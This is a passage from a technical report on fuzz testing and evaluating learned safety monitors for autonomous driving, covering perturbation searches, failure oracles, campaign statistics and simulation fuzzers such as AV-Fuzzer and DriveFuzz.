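Monitors that are separate from the component have a different weakness, which is that they can miss failures caused by the component itself. SelfOracle, which examines only the camera image, caught 41% of the failures that faulty networks caused in sunshine, while monitors that examined a driving network caught between 81% and 91%. The images were normal, so SelfOracle had nothing unusual to detect. Input monitors can still be useful. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that images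 flagged by monitors with no knowledge of the component carried a higher risk of error on average. Many errors could still occur on images that look ordinary.

The forecasting monitor combines both kinds of information. Fog on the camera lens would distort the component's outputs but not a GPS reading. This should make shared failure less likely, unless the controller relies on the same GPS receiver. In that case, one faulty reading could both push the car off course and hide the drift from the monitor.

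### Why the monitors cannot be ranked

The experiments do not show whether perturbations mostly remove alarms or mostly add them. Only Zhou and colleagues perturbed a monitor's inputs while the danger stayed the same, and their count of flipped verdicts combines lost and spurious alarms. The other studies report missed failures and false alarms, in widely varying proportions. Guerin and colleagues' driving monitor mostly stopped the car needlessly. For the changed explanations in *Lost in Fog*, misses and false alarms were about equally common under mild noise (4% and 3% of scenes), but misses were three times as common under severe noise (26% and 8%). Much of this depends on the threshold the designers set, and a different one could reverse the balance.

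Even results from the same simulator may not be comparable. In Udacity, the forecasting monitor predicted 98.5% of violations, and Grewal and colleagues' ensemble of ten caught 79% of failures in what appear to be much the same laps. But the forecasting monitor's prediction counted as correct if a violation occurred at any time in the next three seconds, while the ensemble had to raise its alarm during one particular second, three seconds ahead. The forecasting monitor's violations were also departures of more than 5 metres from the centreline, which happen slightly before the car leaves the road, and it received the true distance from the centreline, which the ensemble did not.

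To rank monitors fairly, a tester would set them all to the same false-alarm rate on clean drives and then keep their thresholds fixed. The tester would apply the same perturbations, both mild and severe, to every monitor's inputs and measure lost true alarms, added false alarms and lost seconds of warning on the same drives.

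## Fuzz testing the monitor on recorded drives

A test with a fixed set of perturbations estimates how often the monitor fails when disturbances follow a chosen distribution. Fuzz testing searches for any disturbance within realistic limits that makes the monitor fail. A developer needs both tests before deployment, because a fleet of cars will meet far more disturbances than any test contains.

If one in 100,000 possible disturbances to a recorded window would cancel its alarm, 10,000 random trials have only about a 10% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance takes about 300,000 trials. At 2 milliseconds per forecast, those trials take ten minutes, so random testing is a realistic option for a single window. But if only one in 100 million disturbances would cancel the alarm, a 95% chance takes about a week per window, and there may be thousands of windows to check.

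A guided search can be much faster than random trials. Suppose an alarm disappears only if eight GPS readings all have errors in the worst tenth of their permitted range. Random trials hit that combination once in 100 million attempts. A guided search changes one reading at a time, keeps the change if the forecast falls and undoes it otherwise, and needs about 220 attempts on average. This works only because each step in the right direction lowers the forecast a little. If the forecast stayed the same until all eight errors were in place, the guided search would do no better than random trials.

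### What researchers have fuzzed so far

Fuzzing began as a way to test the reliability of Unix programs. Google continuously fuzzes more than 1,200 open-source projects, according to *SoK*, a review of fuzzing research (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024).

No published work appears to fuzz a learned driving monitor directly, though this is hard to prove. The search algorithm in Sharifi's thesis looks for dangerous combinations of driving scenario and component behaviour, not for monitor failures. *FuzzSense* (2025) proposes a fuzzing framework for driving software. The "fuzzy" monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses fuzzy logic, which reasons with degrees of truth and is unrelated to fuzz testing. Zhou and colleagues' worst-case attack on artificial-pancreas monitors is closer, but it takes one calculated step instead of searching. A fuzzer for a driving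 monitor therefore has to combine parts of fuzzers for image classifiers, robots and racing cars, and nobody has yet shown how well those parts work together.

### The fuzzing loop

The tester first chooses recorded windows to start from, called seeds. In a search for lost alarms, a good seed is a window in which the monitor raised an alarm on the clean input and a violation followed. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026), a study of fuzzers for image classifiers, likewise starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, since an input that already fails can't reveal a new failure. A few seeds from each of many drives are better than many seeds from one drive, because neighbouring windows share most of their readings.

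The program then alters the window, for example by shifting or delaying the GPS readings, and resets any value beyond its physical limit to that limit. It runs the monitor on the altered window and applies the oracle. If the monitor no longer raises the alarm, the program saves the alteration as a failure. If the alarm remains but the highest forecast has fallen, the program keeps the alteration as a starting point for later rounds. Finally, it shrinks each failure to the smallest alteration that still cancels the alarm, and groups failures that have the same cause.

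```
for each seed window w:
    pool = {no alteration}
    repeat until the budget for w runs out:
        a = pick from pool, favouring low forecasts
        b = a plus one random change, cut back to the limits
        f = highest upper-quantile forecast for w under b
        if f < 0:
            save shrink(w, b) as a failure
        else if f < the forecast under a:
            add b to pool
group the saved failures by cause
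```

In an invented example, the lane-keeping car drifts on a wet road and crosses its limit 2.5 seconds after the window ends. The tester allows GPS errors of up to 10 centimetres, GPS delays of up to 0.4 seconds, one missing reading and a wrong weather label. In each round, the program tries two changes to the best alteration so far.

| Round | Change | Highest forecast (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
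| – | None | +0.21 | Alarm |
| 1 | Random jitter on all GPS readings | +0.24 | Discard |
| 1 | GPS places the car 6 cm too near the centre | +0.13 | Keep |
| 2 | One position estimate from the network is missing | +0.14 | Discard |
| 2 | The weather label is "dry" | +0.11 | Keep |
| 3 | The GPS error grows to 14 cm, cut back to 10 cm | +0.06 | Keep |
| 3 | GPS is 0.4 seconds late | −0.03 | Alarm lost |

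The failure combines a GPS error of 6 centimetres, a wrong label and a delay. To shrink it, the program removes one part at a time. Without the wrong label the forecast is −0.01 and the alarm is still lost, so the label isn't needed. Removing the delay raises the forecast to +0.13, and removing the GPS error raises it to +0.07. Either change restores the alarm, so both faults have to stay. The program then tries smaller values and finds that the alarm returns when the GPS error is reduced to 5 centimetres or the delay to 0.3 seconds. It reports to the engineer that a GPS error of 6 centimetres and a delay of 0.4 seconds together cancel a true alarm. In this example neither fault can do so alone, even at its limit, so the monitor would have passed a test that applied one fault at a time.

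The loop is easy to speed up because a neural network can process many inputs at once. In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Sui (2026) altered, ran and scored a whole batch of inputs together instead of one at a time. Testing image classifiers, they processed up to 40 times as many inputs in the same time and found four times as many violations. Violations increased much less than inputs did, which suggests that extra speed brings diminishing returns and that the choice of inputs still matters.

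### Choosing the guidance

Fuzzers for ordinary software usually use code coverage to decide which altered inputs to keep. They keep an input if it makes the program execute a line or branch that no earlier input reached, because that code may contain undiscovered bugs. This approach doesn't transfer directly to neural networks, which perform much the same calculations for every input. Researchers therefore invented neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose activity has exceeded a threshold at least once during the test. Zhang and Sui's fuzzer uses a measure of this general kind, as do older fuzzers such as DeepHunter and TensorFuzz.

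Evidence has long suggested that such measures are poor guides. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the result stated in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of how many faults a test set reveals. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which considering neuron coverage led to fewer useful test inputs.

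More recent work has made coverage faster to compute but hasn't settled whether it helps. Vekariya and colleagues compared seven coverage measures on four collections of images. The slowest measure divides each unit's range of activity into sections and counts the sections reached, and a campaign using it took more than 52 hours on average. The fastest, which measures how the network's internal representations spread around the centre of each class, took about two hours and achieved comparable results. They combined each measure with three ways of choosing seeds, but ran no campaign without coverage. Their results are therefore a good reason to avoid the slow measures, but can't show that the fast ones work better than fuzzing without coverage guidance.

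For a forecasting monitor, the highest upper-quantile forecast is a more direct guide because it shows how far the alarm is from disappearing. The pseudocode above follows it. This margin helps the search from the first round, whereas a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't help until the search has found a failure. Zhang and Sui define their classifier's property with a similar margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. However, their basic loop rewards an input only for new coverage or an actual violation, not for coming close to one.

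The margin depends on the highest of several forecasts, so the program can discard a useful step. If the forecasts are +0.09, +0.12 and +0.12, for example, a change that lowers only the last one to +0.05 leaves the highest at +0.12. The tester can break such ties by comparing the average of the positive forecasts. The search can also get stuck when every small change raises the forecast, even though a very different alteration would cancel the alarm. Keeping a pool of alterations and occasionally restarting from the clean window both help.

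An engineer with access to the monitor's weights can also calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each reading would move the forecast. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that gradient-based methods uncover defects more effectively than coverage-driven methods, but that retraining a network on the failures from a gradient search did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had uncovered. This suggests that the two methods find different failures, which is a reason to use both. The search also needs random changes, because a gradient does not show whether to drop a reading or change "wet" to "dry".

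Differential fuzzing looks even closer to a consistency test. It runs a program on two similar inputs and searches for the pair whose results differ most. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Frias and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find programs whose running time reveals a secret. For the monitor, the two inputs would be a clean window and its perturbed copy. But the largest shifts in a forecast often leave the alarm unchanged, so the margin is a better target when searching for lost alarms. The difference between the forecasts is useful as a secondary measure of how unstable they are.

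The tester also has to divide the effort among the seeds. Vekariya and colleagues found that existing fuzzers keep returning to the same few seeds. With TensorFuzz's way of choosing seeds, only 7% of them produced a failure, compared with 65% for DeepHunter's and 78% for their own method, which spreads the effort more evenly. In *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend nearly the opposite for ordinary software. When a fuzzer finds a bug, their method copies the fuzzer's current state and continues from there in several branches, on the theory that bugs cluster. With the same total computing time, this found more distinct bugs in 53 of 70 combinations of fuzzer and program.

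A fuzz test of a monitor should first spread its effort evenly across the true alarms. If every true alarm in a random sample of 100 drives gets the same search budget and the search cancels 30 of them, at least 30 of those alarms are fragile within the chosen limits. A search that stayed with the first fragile alarm would not provide this count. Once the engineer knows which alarms are fragile, searching outward from each failure is a good way to find how large the dangerous region around it is.

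### Keeping the altered readings plausible

A search can produce unrealistic errors if its limits are incomplete. For example, if the tester forgets to limit how fast the GPS error can change, the search may well find that an error jumping between +10 and −10 centimetres at every reading cancels the alarm, though possibly no real receiver behaves like that.

Zhang and Sui give each input its own lower and upper bound and make the step size proportional to the distance between them. With a step of 10% of the range, a GPS error between −10 and +10 centimetres changes by 2 centimetres at a time, and a delay between 0 and 0.4 seconds changes by 0.04 seconds. A single step size for both would be too coarse for one or too fine for the other. The bounds apply to each value separately. This is enough for pixel brightness, but for a series of readings the tester also has to limit the change from one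 reading to the next.

Altering the description of a fault is often simpler than altering the readings themselves. Nine GPS readings have nine separate errors, and most combinations of these are unrealistic. A slow drift has only a starting time, a direction and a rate, and every combination within the limits produces a believable series. However, the search can find only the kinds of fault that the tester has described. Adding whole error sequences from other drives partly avoids this, since the search can choose among real sequences and vary when they start.

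Many attacks on neural networks limit the combined size of the errors. Vekariya and colleagues reject such limits for natural disturbances, because fog or a change in the light alters every pixel of an image. The same problem arises with GPS receivers. A steady error of 5 centimetres in each of nine readings has the same combined size, 15 centimetres, as a single jump of 15 centimetres in one reading, but the steady error may be common and the jump rare. Separate limits on size, duration and rate of change distinguish the two.

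*Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents a fuzzer that alters only one interval of a time series at a time. The fuzzer, CPSFuzz, tested the controllers of simulated racing cars by changing the cars' speeds. It chose a stretch of track with few crashes so far, found the matching interval in the sequence of commands, and inserted, removed or replaced commands there. The rest of the sequence stayed the same, so any new behaviour had to come from that interval. Applying the same technique to a monitor's window would show whether an alarm depends mostly on the latest readings or on the whole history.

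Broken software can send values that no sensor would measure, so a short fuzzing campaign with invalid values is also worthwhile. Many programs represent an invalid number as NaN, short for "not a number". In most programming languages, any comparison with NaN is false. If one invalid GPS reading turns the forecasts into NaN, the test "is the highest forecast zero or more?" is false, and the monitor raises no alarm and shows no error message. *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) reports that negative or NaN speed commands led to safety violations in several robots. This campaign should be separate from tests with physically plausible values, because an engineer would fix such a failure with an input check and not by retraining the network.

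### Deciding what counts as a failure

Fuzzers for ordinary software mostly look for crashes, but a monitor can lose an alarm without crashing. Zizyte and colleagues replayed recorded messages to robots and other autonomous machines, altered individual values in the messages, and checked rules such as speed limits and response times. Only one system, an unmanned ground vehicle, had a concrete safety specification from its developers. In that vehicle, 22 of the 27 bugs showed up only as violations of such rules, so looking for crashes alone would have missed them.

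For a recorded drive, the tester can set a better oracle than the alarm alone, because the recording contains what happened next.

| What follows in the recording | Clean alarm | Perturbed alarm | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | On | Off | A true alarm lost, the most serious failure |
| No violation | On | Off | A false alarm lost, which is inconsistent but harmless |
| No violation | Off | On | A false alarm added |
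| Violation | Off | On | A missed violation caught by luck |

The search for lost alarms should count only the first row as a failure. Otherwise its results will fill up with cancelled false alarms, since false alarms often lie close to zero and are easy to cancel.

The recorded future is less certain than it appears, partly because the reference measurement has its own error. A car that crosses its limit by 1 centimetre in the recording may not have crossed it at all, so the tester can require the recorded violation to be, say, at least twice the reference error. The larger problem is that people intervene. If a safety driver takes the wheel when the alarm sounds, the car stays in its lane and the recording makes a correct alarm look false. Seeds with a known violation must therefore come from simulation or from drives in which nobody reacted to the danger. In other recordings, the tester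 can mark the windows before an intervention as undecided. Real drives will provide few usable seeds, whereas simulation can provide thousands.

An alarm lost in one window may return in the next, so it is better to replay the rest of the drive with the same disturbance and count a failure only if the driver gets less warning than a set minimum. The search must then use the same minimum. If it is 2 seconds, the program takes the highest forecast from each window that ends at least 2 seconds before the violation and tries to push all of these forecasts below zero. Each attempt requires several monitor runs, but a driver would notice every failure the search finds.

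Some further rules take almost no effort to check. Every forecast should be a finite number, the 0.995 quantile should never be below the median, and the answer should arrive on time. When Zizyte and colleagues had no stated time limit, they estimated one from normal behaviour, such as three times the longest normal gap between messages. They investigated delays in the ground vehicle this way and found possible infinite loops.

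### Sorting the failures

A successful search may save thousands of failures, most of them variants of a few. In ordinary software, developers can count a group of failures as one bug if a single repair removes them all. A neural network has no faulty line of code to repair, so the tester has to group failures by the smallest set of faults that causes them and by the operational context. For example, failures caused by an inward GPS error plus a delay on a wet road would form one group, whatever the size of the GPS error.

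Automatic grouping works by similarity. *Dance of the ADS* (2024), for example, sorts simulated vehicle collisions into 54 high-risk scenarios by the paths that led to them. One common method joins neighbouring failures into clusters and counts the clusters. Sheikhi and colleagues criticise this method because a new failure that falls between two clusters can merge them and lower the count. In their racing tests, many different crashes along one side of the track ended up in a single cluster.

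They propose a score that can never fall as more failures are found. Each failure gets a bell curve centred on its position along the track, and the score is the area under the outline of all the curves. In their example, failures at 20% and 60% of the track score close to 2 because they are far apart, and a third at 25% raises the score to only 2.6 because its curve overlaps the first. For a monitor, the size of the GPS error and the length of the delay could replace the position along the track. The score depends on the width of the curves, so the tester has to fix the width before comparing two searches.

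### Judging a campaign

Fuzzing relies on chance, so the result of one campaign is a poor guide to the results of the next. Liu and colleagues ran the widely used fuzzer AFL++ on poppler, a program library for PDF files, 20 times with identical settings for 23 hours each. Individual runs found between 1 and 13 distinct bugs.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) recommended repeated trials and a statistical test, and used 30 trials in its own experiments. Schloegel and colleagues examined 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that many skipped the statistical test and that the number of trials ranged from three to 20. They also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully support the claims. The number of trials can change the conclusion. In *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), two fuzzers clearly outperformed a third after ten trials, but all three performed equally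 well after 30. The paper recommends running more trials rather than longer ones when resources are short.

Liu and colleagues suggest running more than 20 campaigns of more than 12 hours each. That number of campaigns is also reasonable for a monitor, but that length is not, because it reflects how long large programs take to fuzz. A tester can plot the number of failure groups found against the number of monitor runs, and extend the campaigns if the curve is still rising at the end.

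Every campaign also needs a random search for comparison, with the same seeds, limits and oracle, as the racing experiment shows. In that experiment, Sheikhi and colleagues gave four fuzzers the same amount of simulated time and reported the median of five runs. The fuzzers included Hypothesis, which generates inputs in search of one that breaks a stated rule, and Atheris, which uses code coverage to guide its search.

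| Fuzzer | Test cases | Share that crashed | Variety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSFuzz | 361 | 47% | 21.06 |
| Random | 499 | 84% | 16.34 |
| Hypothesis | 562 | 90% | 13.54 |
| Atheris | 635 | 44% | 3.28 |

Random search found more varied crashes than either established tool, Hypothesis or Atheris, and Atheris found crashes only in the first 15% of the track. Without random search for comparison, Hypothesis would have looked like a respectable second. The number of failures is a poor measure of success, since random search caused more than twice as many crashes as CPSFuzz but covered less of the track. CPSFuzz's lead in the last column of the table should be read with some caution because its search is designed to raise that score. Its lead in clusters and isolated crashes under the older clustering method is better evidence, because that method did not guide the search. A comparison of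 monitor fuzzers should likewise use a measure that none of them is designed to optimize.

Equal budgets have to include all the work, including any time the guided search spends calculating gradients or shrinking failures. Liu and colleagues likewise count every branch of their search. The tester should also tune the fuzzer on one set of drives and judge it on another. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* found that AFLFast, a modified version of the fuzzer AFL, did well on the programs its makers had used to assess it but no better than AFL on two others.

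If the guided search does not beat random search over 20 or more campaigns, the most likely explanation is that the forecast gives no useful direction. The developer can then use random search, which is simpler, and fast when run in batches.

### What a campaign cannot show

If a guided search finds 500 lost alarms in 100,000 attempts, 0.5% is not the monitor's failure rate, because a better search would have found more lost alarms in the same monitor. To estimate a failure rate, the tester needs field data. In the traced example, the alarm disappears when an inward GPS error of at least 6 centimetres coincides with a delay of 0.4 seconds. If the two coincide in one out of 5,000 logged windows, then 1 in 5,000 is a first estimate of how often this alarm would be lost. The tester can check this estimate by applying disturbances drawn from the logs to the window in the traced example.

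A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, AFL++ failed to find a known security flaw in any of 20 trials, but with their branching method added, it found the flaw in all 20 using the same computing time. Someone who saw only the results for AFL++ without branching might have concluded that the program was safe.

There are several statistical methods for estimating what a search has missed. Baez and colleagues describe one that borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of unseen species from how many they have seen only rarely. Their own method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, to predict the largest difference a fuzzer would find if it ran for longer. They report that the predictions do not underestimate the worst case, but their worked example contradicts this.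 After 3,226 runs on a password checker, the largest difference was 69 program instructions. One of their models predicted a maximum of 43 for the next 1,000 runs, with an interval from 36 to 50, but the fuzzer found a difference of 84. Only the prediction for 20,000 runs had an interval wide enough to include the true maximum of 96. The theory assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, but each attempt in a guided search builds on earlier ones.

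An engineer can also check the fuzzer with less effort by planting a known weakness in a copy of the monitor. For example, the copy could drop its alarm whenever the GPS error is between 7 and 8 centimetres and the delay exceeds 0.3 seconds. If the fuzzer misses this weakness, a clean result on the real monitor means little. Finding it rules out only a badly broken fuzzer, since artificial bugs tend to be easy to find. Schloegel and colleagues note that researchers no longer recommend artificial bugs for comparing fuzzers for this reason.

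"Fuzzing found no lost alarms" could describe an hour's search on three easy windows, so a clean result needs a description of the search. A useful report lists the seeds and their contexts, the limits on each disturbance, the oracle, the number of campaigns and monitor runs, and the results of random search and of the tests with planted weaknesses under the same conditions.

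## Fuzz testing the whole vehicle with the monitor running

A fuzzer that works on recordings can corrupt the monitor's readings, but it can't add dangers that the car didn't meet on the recorded drive. In closed-loop simulation, the fuzzer can add new dangers, such as ice on a bend. When the lane-keeping car reaches the ice, the network may estimate the position correctly and the controller may steer correctly, but the tyres slip and the car slides outwards. The monitor then has to forecast a lane departure that was not caused by a perception error, and its training drives may contain no similar case.

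Researchers have built many fuzzers for simulated driving. Those described here look for failures in the driving software, not in a separate monitor, but a tester can adapt them to test a monitor by changing what they search for and what they count as a failure.

### AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz

AV-Fuzzer alters how the vehicles around the car drive. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, describe a scenario as a timetable of manoeuvres for each nearby vehicle, such as changing lane or speeding up. The search tries to lower a number they call the safety potential:

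$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

Here $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the distance it needs to stop under comfortable braking. If a car has 30 metres of clear road and needs 20 to stop, its safety potential δ is 10 metres. The program measures δ four times a second and scores each run by its lowest value.

A genetic algorithm searches by keeping a population of scenarios, changing manoeuvres at random, swapping vehicles between scenarios and favouring the results with a low safety potential. After a near miss, it pauses the main search to try close variants of that scenario. If the scores stop improving, it generates 1,000 random scenarios and restarts from those least like any it has tried.

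Li and colleagues tested Baidu's Apollo 3.5 in the LGSVL simulator, on one freeway and one urban road. In 20 hours, AV-Fuzzer found 13 crashes, a method based on reinforcement learning found five, and random search found one. The 13 crashes were of five types. In one type, Apollo mistook two vehicles travelling side by side for a single vehicle in the next lane, and accelerated into the nearer one. In another 180 hours, AV-Fuzzer found 46 more crashes but no new type. Over the full 200 hours, the reinforcement learning method found two types and random search found one. Li and colleagues do not report repeating the searches, so the difference in types over 200 hours is better evidence of AV-Fuzzer's advantage than the difference between 13 crashes and five.

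DriveFuzz alters much more of the scene. In *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) let it change the route, the weather, other vehicles and pedestrians, and add invisible puddles that make the road slippery. Its guide is a driving-quality score:

$$\text{score} = -\left(n_{\text{acc}} + n_{\text{brake}} + n_{\text{turn}} + n_{\text{over}} + n_{\text{under}} + \frac{c}{d_{\min}}\right)$$

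The first three terms count moments of hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turning. The next two count moments when the car turns more sharply or less sharply than it is being steered. The last term grows as the car gets closer to another road user, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between them and *c* is an adjustable weight. The program keeps the scenario with the lowest score and adds another vehicle, pedestrian or puddle to it.

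Kim and colleagues found 17 new bugs in the driving system Autoware and 13 in Behavior Agent, a simpler system that comes with the CARLA simulator. Behavior Agent, for example, keeps applying more power while its wheels spin in a puddle, then lurches forward and loses control when it reaches dry road. Kim and colleagues also ran DriveFuzz on Autoware for three six-hour runs with the score and three without, and counted an average of 19 failures with it and 10 without. All 19 came from the same three bugs, so the experiment doesn't show that the score uncovers more bugs.

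Fuzz testing found three further bugs in CARLA, the simulator. In one, Autoware steered further and further left at a junction, but CARLA did not apply the commands properly and the car hit a building. In another, the map listed a lane blocked by gas tanks as open. A developer repairing Autoware would discard both results, but someone testing a monitor could keep the first, because a mechanical fault in a real car can have the same effect and the monitor should warn of the drift whatever causes it.

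A more serious problem for a monitor test is that the simulator measures the distance from the centreline perfectly. The tester should add realistic errors to the distance the monitor receives and use the exact distance only to decide whether a violation occurred.

Some evidence suggests that simulated crashes correspond to real ones. Li and colleagues say that two of their five types of simulated crash resemble accidents reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. In one of those accidents, a Tesla overtook a Pony.ai test car and merged in front of it, and the test car ran into the Tesla. In the sensor-fault experiments described earlier, a real Apollo car reproduced most, but not all, of the simulated violations, so a monitor's most serious failures need checking on a test track.

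### More recent fuzzers

Later fuzzers differ mainly in what guides their search. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) presents SimsV, which changes the type, position and path of obstacles and can favour scenes in which Apollo fails to detect them. It can also use neuron coverage. SimsV found collisions in Apollo 7.0, again in LGSVL. Favouring missed detections suits a monitor test because it leads to the perception failures that a monitor is supposed to catch.

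Causal-Fuzzer searches for varied causes of crashes. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* that the same lane change can be safe when the next lane is empty and dangerous when it is occupied. Causal-Fuzzer alters the routes and speeds of other vehicles. After each run, it builds a graph that links features of the scene to the car's actions, and both to any violation. It keeps scenarios that add new links, and it most often alters the vehicles with the largest estimated effect on the car's actions and on violations. For example, the effect on collisions of having a vehicle on the car's left is the difference between the average collision rates with and without one there.

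On Apollo in LGSVL, Causal-Fuzzer found an average of 98.4 distinct kinds of violation, compared with 42.4 for the best of three other methods, which included AV-Fuzzer and random search. It needed 32.1 scenarios to reach the first critical one, compared with 71.5. The second result is more convincing because the search rewards variety, which is what the first result measures. Causal-Fuzzer also covered more of the links between scenes and actions, but the size of the improvement is unclear. Tang and colleagues give averages of 12.9 and 6.8 in the abstract, an improvement of 90%, but report an improvement of 22% in the introduction.

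*FuzzSense* alters the sensor signal instead of the traffic. It is a design for running several kinds of fuzzer together, with one working example that inserts false points into the lidar data. The car under test ran Autoware.Universe, a newer version of Autoware, in the AWSIM simulator. The car drove on safely when the false points were beside the lane, slowed down when they were in its path, and stopped and could not continue when they were close.

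The paper presents this example as a demonstration of the tool, not a measurement of how well it finds failures. The program tried settings from a grid, with no guided search. Stopping for an apparent wall is also reasonable, so the example shows the danger of false lidar points more than a fault in the planning software. Monitor tests still need to combine such disturbances with altered traffic, because a monitor may cope with a sudden lane change or a false obstacle alone but fail when both occur together.

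### Turning a fuzzer on the monitor

The tester first runs the monitor with its alarms logged but not acted on. The car drives as it would without a monitor, so the simulator shows whether each alarm was right.

The tester also has to decide how early an alarm must come. If a person has to take over, the minimum is the 3 seconds used earlier. The forecasting monitor looks only 3 seconds ahead, so an alarm that comes even one forecast late fails. For automatic braking, the minimum is the time the car needs to stop. The tester should count only alarms from, say, the last ten seconds before the violation, because an alarm that stopped a minute earlier was not a warning of it.

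In a run without a violation, the tester can measure timing from the moment when the car came closest to its limit.

| | Timely alarm | Late alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violation** | Correct warning | Warning too late to act on | Missed violation |
| **No violation** | False alarm before the closest approach | False alarm near or after the closest approach | Correctly silent |

Some false alarms are worse than others. Many engineers would want an alarm if the lane-keeping car came within 5 centimetres of its limit, but an alarm while the car stayed in the middle of the lane can't be justified that way. The tester should report the two kinds separately.

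A search for crashes alone would mostly find violations that the monitor predicts easily. To find violations without a timely alarm, the search has to look for drives that are dangerous but on which the monitor's forecasts stay low. A suitable score is

$$s = \min(D,\,-A)$$

where *D* is the highest true value of the safety metric and *A* is the highest upper-quantile forecast that the monitor made early enough to be useful. A positive score means that the car broke its limit and the monitor gave no timely alarm. These runs are invented:

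| Run | *D* (m) | *A* (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive, no alarm | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Violation with a timely alarm | +0.20 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Near miss, no alarm | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Violation without a timely alarm | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The near miss scores higher than the violation with a timely alarm, because a small change might turn it into a violation that the monitor fails to predict. Adding *D* and −*A* instead of taking the smaller one would not work, because a car that ended up 2 metres over its limit after a clear forecast of +0.50 would score 1.50 even though the monitor predicted the violation.

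The main obstacle is the time each simulation takes. AV-Fuzzer averaged 3.6 minutes per run, and DriveFuzz averaged 150 seconds, 94% of which was spent on simulation. One simulator can complete only about 576 DriveFuzz runs in a day, whereas the forecasting monitor processes a recorded window in milliseconds. Kim and colleagues ran four simulators in parallel and found all their bugs within a week. Because a silent monitor doesn't affect the drive, the tester can evaluate several monitors or alarm quantiles on each simulated run in almost no extra time.

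The monitor must not slow down the rest of the software, though. Measuring neuron coverage would have made Apollo drop camera frames and detect obstacles wrongly, so Pham and colleagues ran the simulation at one-fifth of real-time speed. Someone testing a monitor can also slow the simulation, but this hides any delay in the monitor itself. The tester should measure that delay on the car's own computer and add it to the time of every simulated alarm.

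### Running each scenario with and without intervention

A silent run shows whether an alarm was right, but not whether acting on it would have helped. When the alarm can stop the car, a correct alarm can look false. Suppose the lane-keeping car is drifting, the monitor raises an alarm and the car brakes to a halt inside its lane. No violation follows, but the alarm may have prevented one. The same problem occurs in a recorded drive when a safety driver reacts to an alarm, but in a simulator the tester can rerun the scenario with the intervention switched off.

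| Intervention off | Intervention on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | No violation | The intervention prevented the violation |
| Violation | Violation | The alarm was absent or late, or the intervention failed |
| No violation | No violation | Any intervention was unnecessary |
| No violation | Violation | The intervention caused the violation |

An intervention can cause a violation, for example if the car stops on a fast road and the vehicle behind hits it. How often that happens in a simulator depends on how the other vehicles behave. Some of DriveFuzz's vehicles obey the traffic rules, but others drive straight to their destination whatever is in the way and will hit any car that stops in front of them. To judge an emergency stop fairly, the tester needs simulated vehicles that brake as real drivers do.

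DriveFuzz's rules would also need changing. They count a car that stands still for 60 seconds without a legitimate reason as a failure, so DriveFuzz might report a successful emergency stop as a bug. Its driving-quality score penalises hard braking, so with the intervention on, the search would favour scenarios in which the monitor stops the car, whether or not there is danger. It is better to search with the intervention off and switch it on only for the scenarios the search selects.

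The comparison also assumes that the two runs would be identical without the intervention. Simulators don't guarantee this, and one of the CARLA bugs that Kim and colleagues reported was occasionally inconsistent results. The tester can fix the random seeds and check that the car follows the same path in both runs until the first alarm. If the paths separate earlier, the intervention did not cause the difference. If the simulator can save its complete state, the tester can run a cleaner test by continuing both runs from the moment of the alarm.

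Otherwise the tester has to run both versions several times. Suppose a violation occurs in 7 of 10 runs with the intervention off and in 2 of 10 with it on. If the intervention had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. With 14 of 20 and 4 of 20, the probability falls to about 0.4%. Those 40 runs take 100 minutes at DriveFuzz's speed, which is another reason to pair only selected scenarios.

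The run that led the search to select a scenario must not count among the repeats. For example, a scenario might end in a violation in only 20% of runs, and the search might select it after one of those runs. If the tester then runs it once with an intervention that has no effect, there is an 80% chance of no violation, and the monitor will appear to have prevented one. New runs both with and without the intervention remove this bias.

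### Crashes that no alarm could prevent

If another vehicle swerves into the car from half a metre away, a monitor can't give 3 seconds of warning. Counting such crashes as missed violations makes the monitor look worse than it is. A search for missed violations will also find many of these crashes, because they are an easy way to get a high score.

Fuzzers have tried to exclude unavoidable crashes in advance. Li and colleagues count a crash only if the car was at fault, either because it followed too closely or because it failed to give way. DriveFuzz starts other road users at a distance and limits vehicles to 20 miles an hour and pedestrians to 6. Even so, four of the 30 bugs it found in driving systems are failures to avoid someone who runs into the car from behind or from the side. A careful driver might sometimes avoid such a collision, but a monitor that can only brake could make it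 worse.

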